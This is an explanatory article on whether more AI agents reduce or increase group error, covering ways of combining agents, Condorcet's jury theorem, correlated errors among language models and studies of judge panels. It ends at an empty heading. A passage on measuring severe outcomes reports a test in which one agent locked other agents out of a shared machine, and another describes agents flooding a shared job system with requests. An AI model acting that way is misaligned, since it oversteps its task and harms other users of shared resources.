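# Does Adding More AI Agents Reduce or Increase Group Error?

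## How agents are combined and how group error is measured

An AI agent is a running instance of a language model with its own prompt and context (the text available to the model as it works). Most agents also have tools, such as web search or a command line, and work in a loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and acts again. A developer can start ten or a thousand agents from the same model, give each part of a job or ask them all the same question, and then combine their outputs.

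Developers combine agents partly because a single agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once and does one thing at a time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares agents to the machines in a computer network, which also have limited memory and can fail, and which engineers have long used in groups. Developers also want reliability. A language model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so they collect several answers and hope that the mistakes will cancel out or that one agent will catch another's. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, gives conditions under which this hope is justified. Agents may not meet those conditions, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Each message between agents also adds another chance of error.

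One of the largest systems used 1,000 agents, all running on one model, to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning a proof in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the work in November 2026, and Martin (2026) describes the set-up in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One lead agent split the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers, which worked in separate virtual machines. They all used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work, and they finished in 28.7 hours.

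Anthropic also gives many of its business customers the opposite advice. Its *Building agents* (2026) recommends merging many subagents (agents that work under a coordinating agent) back into a single agent, because in comparisons across several companies' systems a single agent frequently did better work, often faster and for less money.

### Five arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, each agent answers the same question without seeing the others' answers, and a rule then combines the answers. A majority vote takes the answer that more than half of the agents gave. When there are many possible answers, a plurality vote takes the most common one. Some products run the agents in parallel and leave the combining to a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* describes a feature from October 2026 that sends one request to several agents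 at once and lets the user inspect the results.

Agents can also discuss a question by answering it, reading one another's answers and reasons, and answering again, usually for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. During discussion, an agent can correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Because the agents have influenced one another, their final answers are no longer independent evidence.

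When agents divide the work, each does a different part and someone has to combine the parts. The Fermat team worked this way, as did the agents that translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, hundreds of agents rewrote files in parallel, with two reviewers on each file. Because only one agent does each part, a mistake can't be outvoted and ends up in the result unless a reviewer or a test catches it.

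The agents in a population trade, post, copy and bargain in a shared environment, each for its own purposes. Unlike a team, they don't have to produce a joint result, so there is no single answer to mark right or wrong. Researchers can instead examine the state the population ends up in, such as a convention that all its members follow although few would have chosen it alone.

Finally, agents may share only a resource. They don't need to exchange messages, but whatever one agent uses is unavailable to the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

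Real systems mix these methods, and the labels in the research literature do not always match them. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group: independent, decentralized (agents debate), centralized (an orchestrating agent directs the rest) and hybrid. Their "independent" agents did not vote, as the label might suggest. A program joined their outputs together without comparing them, so that design's poor scores on several tasks are not evidence against voting.

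### Three measures of group error

The average error rate is the share of questions or tasks that the group gets wrong. Kim and colleagues calculate it as E = 1 − P, where P is the share of tasks solved, and divide the group's E by the single agent's. A ratio above 1 means that the group made more errors. Percentage changes are easier to interpret alongside the underlying rates, because their size depends on whether they are calculated from successes or errors. On a set of financial-analysis tasks, their centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. The error rate fell from 65.1% to 36.9%, a relative decrease of about 43%.

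That work also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, which estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. The ratio of actual error rates was much lower, around 1.1 to 1.3.

Variation between runs is a separate measure, found by giving the same group the same task repeatedly and comparing the results. *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), describes a demonstration in which Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a program of 116,000 lines. A single agent found between 14 and 27 of them, depending on the run, while a workflow of many agents found 66 each time. The group therefore missed fewer bugs and varied less between runs, though the report gives no computing budget for either side, which matters below. Low variation does not guarantee accuracy, because a group whose members all hold the same false belief will give the same wrong answer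 on every run.

The third measure is how often something severe happens, which requires first deciding what counts as severe. Anthropic's researchers told three copies of a model, none aware of the others, to rewrite one program in three different languages. They ran the test 120 times for each model and counted, among other outcomes, the runs in which one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out of the machine. Measuring rare outcomes takes many runs. If a severe outcome occurs in 1% of runs, an experimenter who does only five runs will miss it about 95% of the time, and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

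An invented example shows how the measures can favor different systems. A company has 100 invoices to check every day and tries two systems for 100 days each. A single agent gets about 10 invoices wrong each day, always between 8 and 12. A team of five, in which a lead agent passes instructions to four helpers, gets 4 wrong on each of 95 days. On each of the other 5 days, the lead misreads the currency, the helpers follow its instructions, and the team gets 60 wrong.

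The extra agents reduce the average from 10 errors a day to 6.8, since (95 × 4 + 5 × 60) / 100 = 6.8. But while the team makes only 4 errors on 95 days in 100, it makes 60 on the other 5, getting more than half the invoices wrong, which never happened before. The team is still better for the company if a clerk can correct each wrong invoice later for the same small sum, but not if 60 wrong payments at once would empty the account.

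### What a fair comparison needs

Groups usually use more computation than single agents, so a comparison has to give both the same amount. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that groups use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) for equivalent tasks. Each agent needs its own copy of the context, and the agents write messages and summaries for one another. With ten times the tokens, a single agent could also think for longer, check its work or start again. If a group beats a single agent that had fewer tokens, the extra tokens may explain the result.

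The way the budget is counted also matters. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) equalizes "thinking tokens", the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, and excludes prompts and final answers. Under this budget, single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require chaining several facts together. The paper's explanation is that a message between agents can lose information about the problem but cannot add any. If anything, this count favors groups, because it ignores the extra copies of the context that their members have to read. Kim and colleagues instead equalized the maximum number of reasoning steps, giving the single agent more rounds to compensate for working alone. This is a looser match because one step can use far more tokens than another.

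A fair comparison also requires giving communicating and separate agents the same task. Anthropic set 45 communicating agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and compared them with agents working separately. The communicating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group found roughly three times as many per token. But the separate agents were told to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

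The single-agent baseline is the result of one agent on the same task, and how it is measured can greatly affect the comparison. The agent may give a single "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, or the experimenter may draw many answers from the model and keep the most common, a method known as self-consistency. Using results published by Jwalapuram and colleagues, *PACE* (2026) found that groups beat the greedy answer in 42% of comparisons but beat self-consistency in only 25%. Both figures somewhat understate how well the groups did, because the published baselines were the best scores observed. In another set of results that *PACE* examines, however, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 percentage points with a similar amount of computing.

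Researchers classify self-consistency as a single-agent baseline, but it takes a plurality vote over separate answers from one model, so it is a panel of copies. When a debating team loses to self-consistency, the result shows that discussion did worse than voting, not that several agents did worse than one.

Comparing one agent with one team of five does not isolate the effect of group size, even with an equal budget and a clear baseline. The team also has messages, perhaps a lead, and a step at which someone merges the work, and any of these could account for the difference. A test of only two sizes cannot show whether the third agent helped and the fifth did harm. An earlier version of the Fermat proof took dozens of agents 11 days, and the later one took 1,000 agents 28.7 hours, but the two efforts differed in more than team size. The model and the tools had changed, a researcher had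 directed only the first effort, and the larger team started with 47 auxiliary results from the earlier proof.

To isolate the effect of team size, an experimenter has to change the number of agents and hold everything else constant. Mieczkowski and colleagues came close, but they let token use rise with team size and reported it alongside the time saved. They gave the same sets of twenty programming subtasks to teams of one to five copies of a model and ran each trial five times. On tasks whose parts mostly had to be done in order, teams with work assigned in advance finished 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

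When group sizes are compared with everything else held equal, it is not obvious whether to fix the budget per agent or the total budget. If each agent keeps the same budget, the total grows with the group, and the experiment tests whether an extra agent helps when it comes with extra budget. If the total stays fixed, each agent gets a smaller share as the group grows, and the experiment tests whether fewer agents would do better by thinking for longer. More agents can help under the first rule and hurt under the second without the results contradicting each other.

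### Copies of one model and groups of different models

Most of the groups described so far consist of copies of a single model, including the 1,000 Fermat agents and each team that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested. Copies can behave differently because their prompts and contexts may differ and models pick words with some randomness, but they are still similar enough to cause problems. When Anthropic had a group of agents build a game together, 18 of 30 gave their first branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Choosing the same name is harmless, but misreading a question in the same way is not, because a vote can only remove errors that the voters don't share. Researchers measure this overlap as error correlation, written ρ, where 0 means that two agents' errors have no linear relation and 1 means that they always err together.

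Different models might be expected to make the same errors less often than copies of one model, which is the argument for mixing them. But a mixed group is harder to judge. Copies are all about equally accurate, so any of them can serve as the baseline. A mixed group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one. Suppose three models are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote is then right about 87% of the time, which is well above the members' average of 77% but worse than the best model alone. To use the best model alone, however, the developer has to know which one it is, and finding out requires questions whose answers are already known.

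Mixing models also makes the effect of group size harder to measure, because adding a different model changes the group's average ability and how much its errors overlap, as well as the number of agents. Adding a copy changes only the number, so experiments on size are cleaner with copies. However, if a panel of copies stops improving at five members, a panel of different models might not.

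## Condorcet's jury theorem and the conditions it needs

The oldest and most exact theory of group error concerns panels, whose members answer separately and then vote. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet applied probability theory to the votes of courts and assemblies in his *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions*. He wanted to know under what conditions the majority decision of such a body is probably true (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989).

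The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states Condorcet's theorem in modern form. A group of n voters chooses between two options, one right and one wrong. Every voter has the same probability p, greater than 1/2, of choosing the right one. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as n increases through the odd numbers, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

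For an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The formula adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give this probability as 0.753 with 11 voters, 0.926 with 51 and 0.979 with 101.

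To see why the probability rises, consider what two extra voters can do. They can overturn a majority only if it leads by a single vote and both of them vote against it. When a panel grows from one voter to three, the newcomers rescue a wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and spoil a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the step from 0.600 to 0.648. In general, going from n voters to n + 2 changes the panel's accuracy by

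C(n, (n − 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2) × (2p − 1).

The last factor is positive when p is above 1/2, so each added pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right. Adding one voter to an odd-sized group doesn't change its accuracy if a coin toss settles ties, so four voters are right exactly as often as three, and two as often as one.

When voters are only slightly better than chance, the majority's accuracy rises slowly as more are added. If each voter's probability of being correct is p = 0.51, List and Goodin put the majority's accuracy at 0.527 with 11 voters and 0.737 with 1,001.

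### What goes wrong without each condition

When p is below 1/2, the factor 2p − 1 is negative, so each extra pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At p = 0.4, a single voter does better than any larger panel, and the majority is right with probability 0.352 for three voters, 0.247 for 11 and 0.021 for 101. By symmetry, these are also the probabilities that the majority is wrong at p = 0.6, as in the earlier example.

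Condorcet repeatedly called the competence of the voters, p, more important than any other structural factor in voting, according to Urken in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*. The votes alone do not show whether the voters' average accuracy is above or below 1/2. Goodin points out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, its average accuracy could be 0.60 or 0.40, depending on which side is right. Here too, a developer needs questions with known answers to find out which.

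A panel can approach certainty as it grows even if its voters aren't equally accurate. List and Goodin note that a jury theorem still holds if the average accuracy is above 1/2, and *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for independent voters who differ in accuracy. But adding voters to such a panel can make it less accurate, because the newcomers may be much worse than the existing members, like the two 70% models that joined a 90% one in the previous section.

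If votes are not independent, adding more may not improve accuracy. If 101 agents all copy the answer of one agent with accuracy 0.6, their majority is right 60% of the time. Partial copying can be just as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. If everyone has an accuracy of 0.6 when answering alone and each follower copies the leader half the time, a follower can be right when the leader is wrong only by not copying. The follower's accuracy in that case is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the majority of a large panel will almost certainly be wrong too. As more agents are added, the panel's accuracy therefore tends to 0.6, the same as the leader's. If the followers copied less than a sixth of the time, they would still be right more often than not when the leader was wrong, and the panel's accuracy would approach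 1.

Voters can make the same errors without communicating. A secret ballot stops them from influencing one another, but they may have heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method. Copies of a language model can likewise make the same errors because they share their training and often their prompt.

But dependence does not always make a vote worse. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) constructs a panel of three in which all are right with probability 0.5, exactly two with probability 0.3 and none with probability 0.2. Each member has an accuracy of 0.7 and their successes correlate strongly, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, against 78.4% for independent voters. The panel does slightly better because all three members are wrong whenever the majority is wrong, so no correct votes are outvoted.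 The theorem's guarantee relies on independence, and without it the majority's accuracy depends on how the members' errors overlap.

### When some questions are harder than others

An agent's accuracy on a benchmark is an average over questions, and it can be above 1/2 even if the agent is usually wrong on some of them. Suppose that half the questions in a set are easy, so that each agent gets them right with probability 0.85, and half are hard, with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the agents answer each question independently. Each agent's average accuracy is then 0.625. A majority of 101 such agents would be right on little more than half of the questions, whereas putting 0.625 into the theorem's formula gives more than 99%.

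| Agents in the panel | Easy questions (0.85) | Hard questions (0.4) | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.646 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 0.247 | 0.622 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.021 | 0.511 |

The panel improves at first because accuracy rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. Going from one agent to three raises accuracy by 0.089 on the easy half and lowers it by 0.048 on the hard half. The gains then shrink faster than the losses, because the panel soon gets almost every easy question right but can still get many more of the hard ones wrong. The step from three agents to five adds 0.034 on the easy half and subtracts 0.035 on the hard half, and the step to seven adds 0.015 and subtracts 0.028. A developer would therefore conclude that voting helps after testing only one agent and three, but that it hurts after testing only one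 and 101.

Which of the theorem's conditions fails depends on whether we consider a single hard question or the whole set. On a single hard question, the agents are independent but worse than chance. Across the whole set, they are better than chance but no longer independent, because one agent's mistake is a sign that the question is hard. After one wrong answer, the probability that the question is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the next agent's expected accuracy falls from 0.625 to 0.49.

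Philosophers have found the same difficulty in human juries. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both premises at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which premise is in doubt depends on what one holds fixed. If one fixes everything that affects several jurors, such as the evidence and the witnesses, their votes are plausibly independent, but in some cases the evidence is misleading and most jurors will get it wrong. If one instead averages over all cases, jurors are plausibly right more often than not, but the shared evidence makes their votes dependent. Condorcet had already taken up part of the problem in Part IV of the *Essai*, where the complications Urken lists include voters whose accuracy varies between decisions and voters who influence one another.

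Independence is unusually easy to separate from accuracy when the voters are copies of a language model. Sasahara and colleagues note that repeated answers to one question are exactly independent if the model, the prompt and the settings stay fixed. The group's error then depends on how accuracy varies from question to question.

The theorem can therefore be applied to one question at a time to find the accuracy that majority voting approaches as the panel grows. Let p_k be the probability that an agent answers question k correctly. By the law of large numbers, the share of agents who answer that question correctly approaches p_k as the panel grows. The majority's chance of being right tends to 1 if p_k is above 1/2 and to 0 if p_k is below 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 if p_k is exactly 1/2. Averaged over the set, the panel's accuracy tends to the share of questions with p_k above 1/2, plus half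 the share with p_k equal to 1/2. In the example, this limit is 0.5.

In the limit of a very large panel, the majority's answer to each question depends only on whether the agents' accuracy on that question is above or below 0.5. Large panels can therefore do much better or much worse than their members' average. If agents have an accuracy of 0.55 on 60% of questions and 0.1 on the rest, a single agent scores 0.37 and a very large panel scores 0.60. If they have an accuracy of 1 on half the questions and 0.49 on the rest, a single agent scores 0.745 and a very large panel scores 0.50.

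*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) proves a bound on how much voting can change accuracy when there are two possible answers. The gap between a single agent's accuracy and the accuracy that voting approaches as agents are added is at most the average of 2 × p_k × (1 − p_k) over the questions. Here p_k is the probability that an agent answers question k correctly, so the expression is the probability that exactly one of two agents is right. Voting therefore changes accuracy little when a model gives nearly the same answers on every run. In the example of easy and hard questions, the bound is 0.37 and the actual gap is 0.125.

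The encyclopedia gives a theorem under which adding voters never hurts, even if it doesn't bring certainty. The theorem still assumes independence on each question, but it replaces "always better than chance" with a weaker condition: each accuracy above 1/2 must be at least as common as the accuracy equally far below it. For example, 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4. Adding voters two at a time then never lowers the majority's accuracy, which approaches the limit just derived. If 60% of questions have an accuracy of 0.6 and 40% have 0.4, one agent scores 0.52, 11 score 0.55, and the limit is 0.60. The set with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.4 violates the condition because half of its questions have an accuracy of 0.4 and none have 0.6. Its high average comes from easy questions, on which more votes can add almost nothing.

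### When there are more than two answers

List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality votes among more than two options. If each independent voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. An agent can meet this condition even if it is wrong most of the time. With five options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, any accuracy above 1/5 is enough.

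When there are more than two options, a group's accuracy depends on how likely its members are to choose the strongest wrong answer. For 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, List and Goodin calculate that the right answer wins outright with probability 0.873 if each voter chooses among three wrong answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With two wrong answers, chosen with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, the figure drops to 0.692. With only one wrong answer, which is the two-option case, it drops to 0.021.

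Suppose a panel of agents has to work out the overall change in a price that a shop cuts by 20% and then raises by 20%. The right answer is a 4% fall. Agents that make arithmetic errors will give various wrong numbers, and each number will seldom get many votes. Agents that assume the two percentages cancel out will all answer "no change". If more than half the panel makes that mistake, adding members makes the wrong answer more certain to win. The same thing happens with less than half the votes if "no change" is more common than the right answer.

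The limit of voting therefore needs only a small revision. Fortuna and Bertalanič, building on work by Chen and colleagues that divided questions into easy and hard, prove that plurality accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. Their proof also shows that the speed depends on δ, the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of a wrong one. With n votes, the chance that the wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one is at most e^(−nδ²/2). For a gap of 0.2, about 150 votes guarantee that this chance is below 5%. For a gap of 0.05, it takes about 2,400, since a quarter of the gap requires sixteen times as many votes. These are worst-case figures and fewer votes usually suffice, but when the two leading answers are close, a panel of ordinary size may be far from its limit.

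Another problem is that small panels often tie when there are many options, and List and Goodin count a tie as a failure. If each voter has a 0.34 probability of choosing the right answer and a 0.33 probability of choosing each of two wrong ones, 11 voters produce a clear and correct winner only 26.8% of the time, compared with 34% for one voter.

### Why a good panel often looks divided

A person who consults several AI advisers may see their separate answers as well as the result of the vote. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often that person would see a divided panel if all the theorem's conditions held. They define visible dissent as a split with at least two votes on each side, because a single dissenting vote could simply be one adviser's mistake.

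A panel avoids such a split in only four ways: none of its n members is right, one is, all but one are, or all are. Subtracting the probabilities of these outcomes from 1 gives

P(split) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1) × (np + 1 − p) − p^(n − 1) × (n(1 − p) + p).

With 20 advisers at an accuracy of 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits about 61% of the time, since the advisers cast two wrong votes on average. For any accuracy short of perfect, a split becomes almost certain as the panel grows. The formula gives the same result for an accuracy of 0.9 as for 0.1, so a split alone gives no information about which side is right.

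The size of the lead helps show how likely the majority is to be right, provided that the accuracy p is known and above 1/2. A majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). At an accuracy of 0.7, a panel of 14 is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when it splits 8 to 6. The probability depends on the lead and not on the total number of votes, so a result of 51 to 49 is as good evidence as one of 8 to 6, because the remaining votes cancel out.

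As a panel grows, the chances of a correct majority and of a visible split both approach 1. Which rises faster depends on whether the advisers' accuracy is above or below 4/5. The reason is easiest to see from the opposite events, a wrong majority and a nearly unanimous panel, whose chances both shrink towards 0.

When the majority of a large panel is wrong, the vote is most likely to be close, with about half the votes on each side. If there are n advisers and each is right with probability p, each such pattern of votes has probability of about (p(1 − p))^(n/2). There are roughly 2^n patterns, so the chance of a wrong majority shrinks by a factor of about 4p(1 − p) for every two advisers added. Near-unanimity requires almost everyone to be right, and its chance shrinks by a factor of about p² for every two advisers added. The two factors are equal when p² = 4p(1 − p), which gives p = 4/5.

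At an accuracy of 0.9, the factors are 0.36 for wrong majorities and 0.81 for near-unanimity, so wrong majorities become rare much sooner. At an accuracy of 0.8 or higher, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. Below 0.8, a split eventually becomes more likely. It first becomes at least as likely as a correct majority at 6 advisers when the accuracy is 0.6, at 14 when it is 0.7 and at 32 when it is 0.75.

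Majority voting can work even when each adviser's accuracy is below 4/5. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases, the panel splits in 95.3%, and both happen in 89%. Adding advisers still makes the majority more reliable. The 4/5 boundary concerns what an onlooker sees. Sasahara and colleagues leave open whether people trust a panel less when they see it split, because their work is mathematical and includes no user experiment.

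Too much agreement among advisers can be a worse sign than a split, because it can mean they share errors. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all of them are wrong on about one question in twenty million. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated a panel with the same accuracy but strongly correlated errors, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 66, and the panel split on only 63% of questions. Someone who knows the advisers' accuracy could therefore compare how often they split with how often independent advisers would, and suspect shared errors if they split less often.

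Questions of uneven difficulty complicate this test, as they do the theorem. Sasahara and colleagues compare 14 advisers with an accuracy of 0.7 on every question with 14 whose accuracy is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half. Both panels have the same average accuracy, and the advisers in each answer independently on each question, but the split rate falls from 95% to 73%. A correct majority also becomes more likely than a split, although the average accuracy is below 4/5. A tester who did not separate the easy questions from the hard ones could mistake these changes for a sign that the advisers share errors.

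## How often language models make the same mistakes

How much a panel gains from extra agents depends on how much the agents' mistakes overlap, and several research groups have measured this overlap in language models. Researchers often express it as the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the panel's correlated votes.

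### Counting correlated votes

Give each agent a score of 1 on a question it gets right and 0 on a question it gets wrong, so that the panel's average score is the share of its members who are right. If every agent has accuracy p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of n scores is the sum of their n variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents, each of which is ρp(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, in the form that appears in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026):

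Var = (p(1 − p) / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent scores would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and this m is the effective number of votes. The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the same expression in 1965, and Fortuna and Bertalanič credit its application to correlated juries to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992).

When the correlation ρ is above 0, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows and never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.4, nine agents are worth 2.1 independent votes and a thousand are worth 2.5.

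| Agents in the panel | Effective votes, ρ = 0.1 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.4 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The formula describes how much the vote share varies, which is not enough to determine how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that Ladha showed a majority can still outperform the average voter when votes correlate, though its advantage shrinks as the correlation rises. The paper also notes that panels with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlation can have very different majority accuracies.

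Two invented panels illustrate this. In both, the agents answer independently of one another on any given question, as copies of one model do. Panel A's agents are 85% accurate on half the questions and 55% accurate on the rest. Panel B's agents are 75% accurate on nine-tenths of the questions and 25% accurate on the rest. Both panels have an average accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.107, which limits each to about 9.3 effective votes, however many agents it has. But as agents are added, the accuracy of panel A's majority approaches 100%, while that of panel B's approaches 90%, because its agents are usually wrong on a tenth of the questions.

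A large enough panel can be more accurate than its ceiling on effective votes implies. Boland, Proschan and Tong studied juries whose members sometimes copy an opinion leader, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) converts that influence into correlations. If each follower copies the leader with probability r, two followers correlate at r², because their answers are linked only when both copy. Followers who copy one time in ten therefore correlate at 0.01, which puts the ceiling at 100 effective votes. But if the followers' accuracy is 0.6 and they copy this rarely, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the panel grows, for the reasons given in the previous section. A large enough panel therefore does better than 100 independent votes would.

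### Nine judges from seven developers

Developers often use language models to grade other models' work, and some use a panel of these judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested such a panel with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

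Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The correlation between any two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96. All nine were right on 290 pairs and all wrong on 51. If they had had the same error rates but independent errors, all nine would have been right on about 29 pairs and all wrong on none.

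The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. The difference is two pairs in a thousand, and an arbitrary rule broke 11 ties in the panel's votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Results were similar on two other sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two answers to a prompt, except that the best judge clearly outperformed the panel.

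| Test | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Estimate for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge changed from test to test. Qwen3-32B came first on the main test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A developer without an answer key can't tell which judge is best, and picking one at random would give an average accuracy of 67.5% on the main test. The panel's vote was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than that. Removing one judge improved the panel's accuracy in six cases out of nine, and removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

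Kohli also estimated how many effective votes a panel of ten people would have, by drawing ten of the hundred human labels for each pair. The panel had 5.8 effective votes on the main test, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which implies correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. People seem to err more independently than models, but this test exaggerates the difference. The most common human label defines the right answer, so people can never be wrong as a group, whereas the models were all wrong on 51 pairs. If most annotators misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counts as correct, and any model that avoids it is scored as wrong.

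### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kohli's correlation treats two judges as sharing a mistake whenever both are wrong, even if they chose different labels. When there are several options, wrong votes do the most harm if they go to the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same answer when both are wrong. They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared team designs.

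One study compared the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random guessing among them would have produced agreement a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for guessing. The HELM pair that agreed most often, a Google model and one from a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

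This measure leaves out how often two models are both wrong, so it can't go into the effective-votes formula. Its baseline is also too low, because wrong options are seldom equally likely to be chosen. A test writer usually includes one that reflects a common misunderstanding, and two unrelated models could both choose it. Why the models agree on a wrong option matters little to a developer who wants to hold a vote, however, because that option gets their votes either way.

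Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and then simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so not all of the 20% is error. But if one model underrates an applicant, another won't necessarily rate them correctly.

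In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and a vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly. On the questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. The vote did score lower than the best model, but it beat 11 of the 15 models and the average model's score of 74.6%.

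They also report that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers but voting fails to bring them out. This figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions. Many of the lone right answers may therefore be lucky guesses, and no way of combining the votes could have recovered knowledge the models didn't have.

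### Numerical estimates and forecasts

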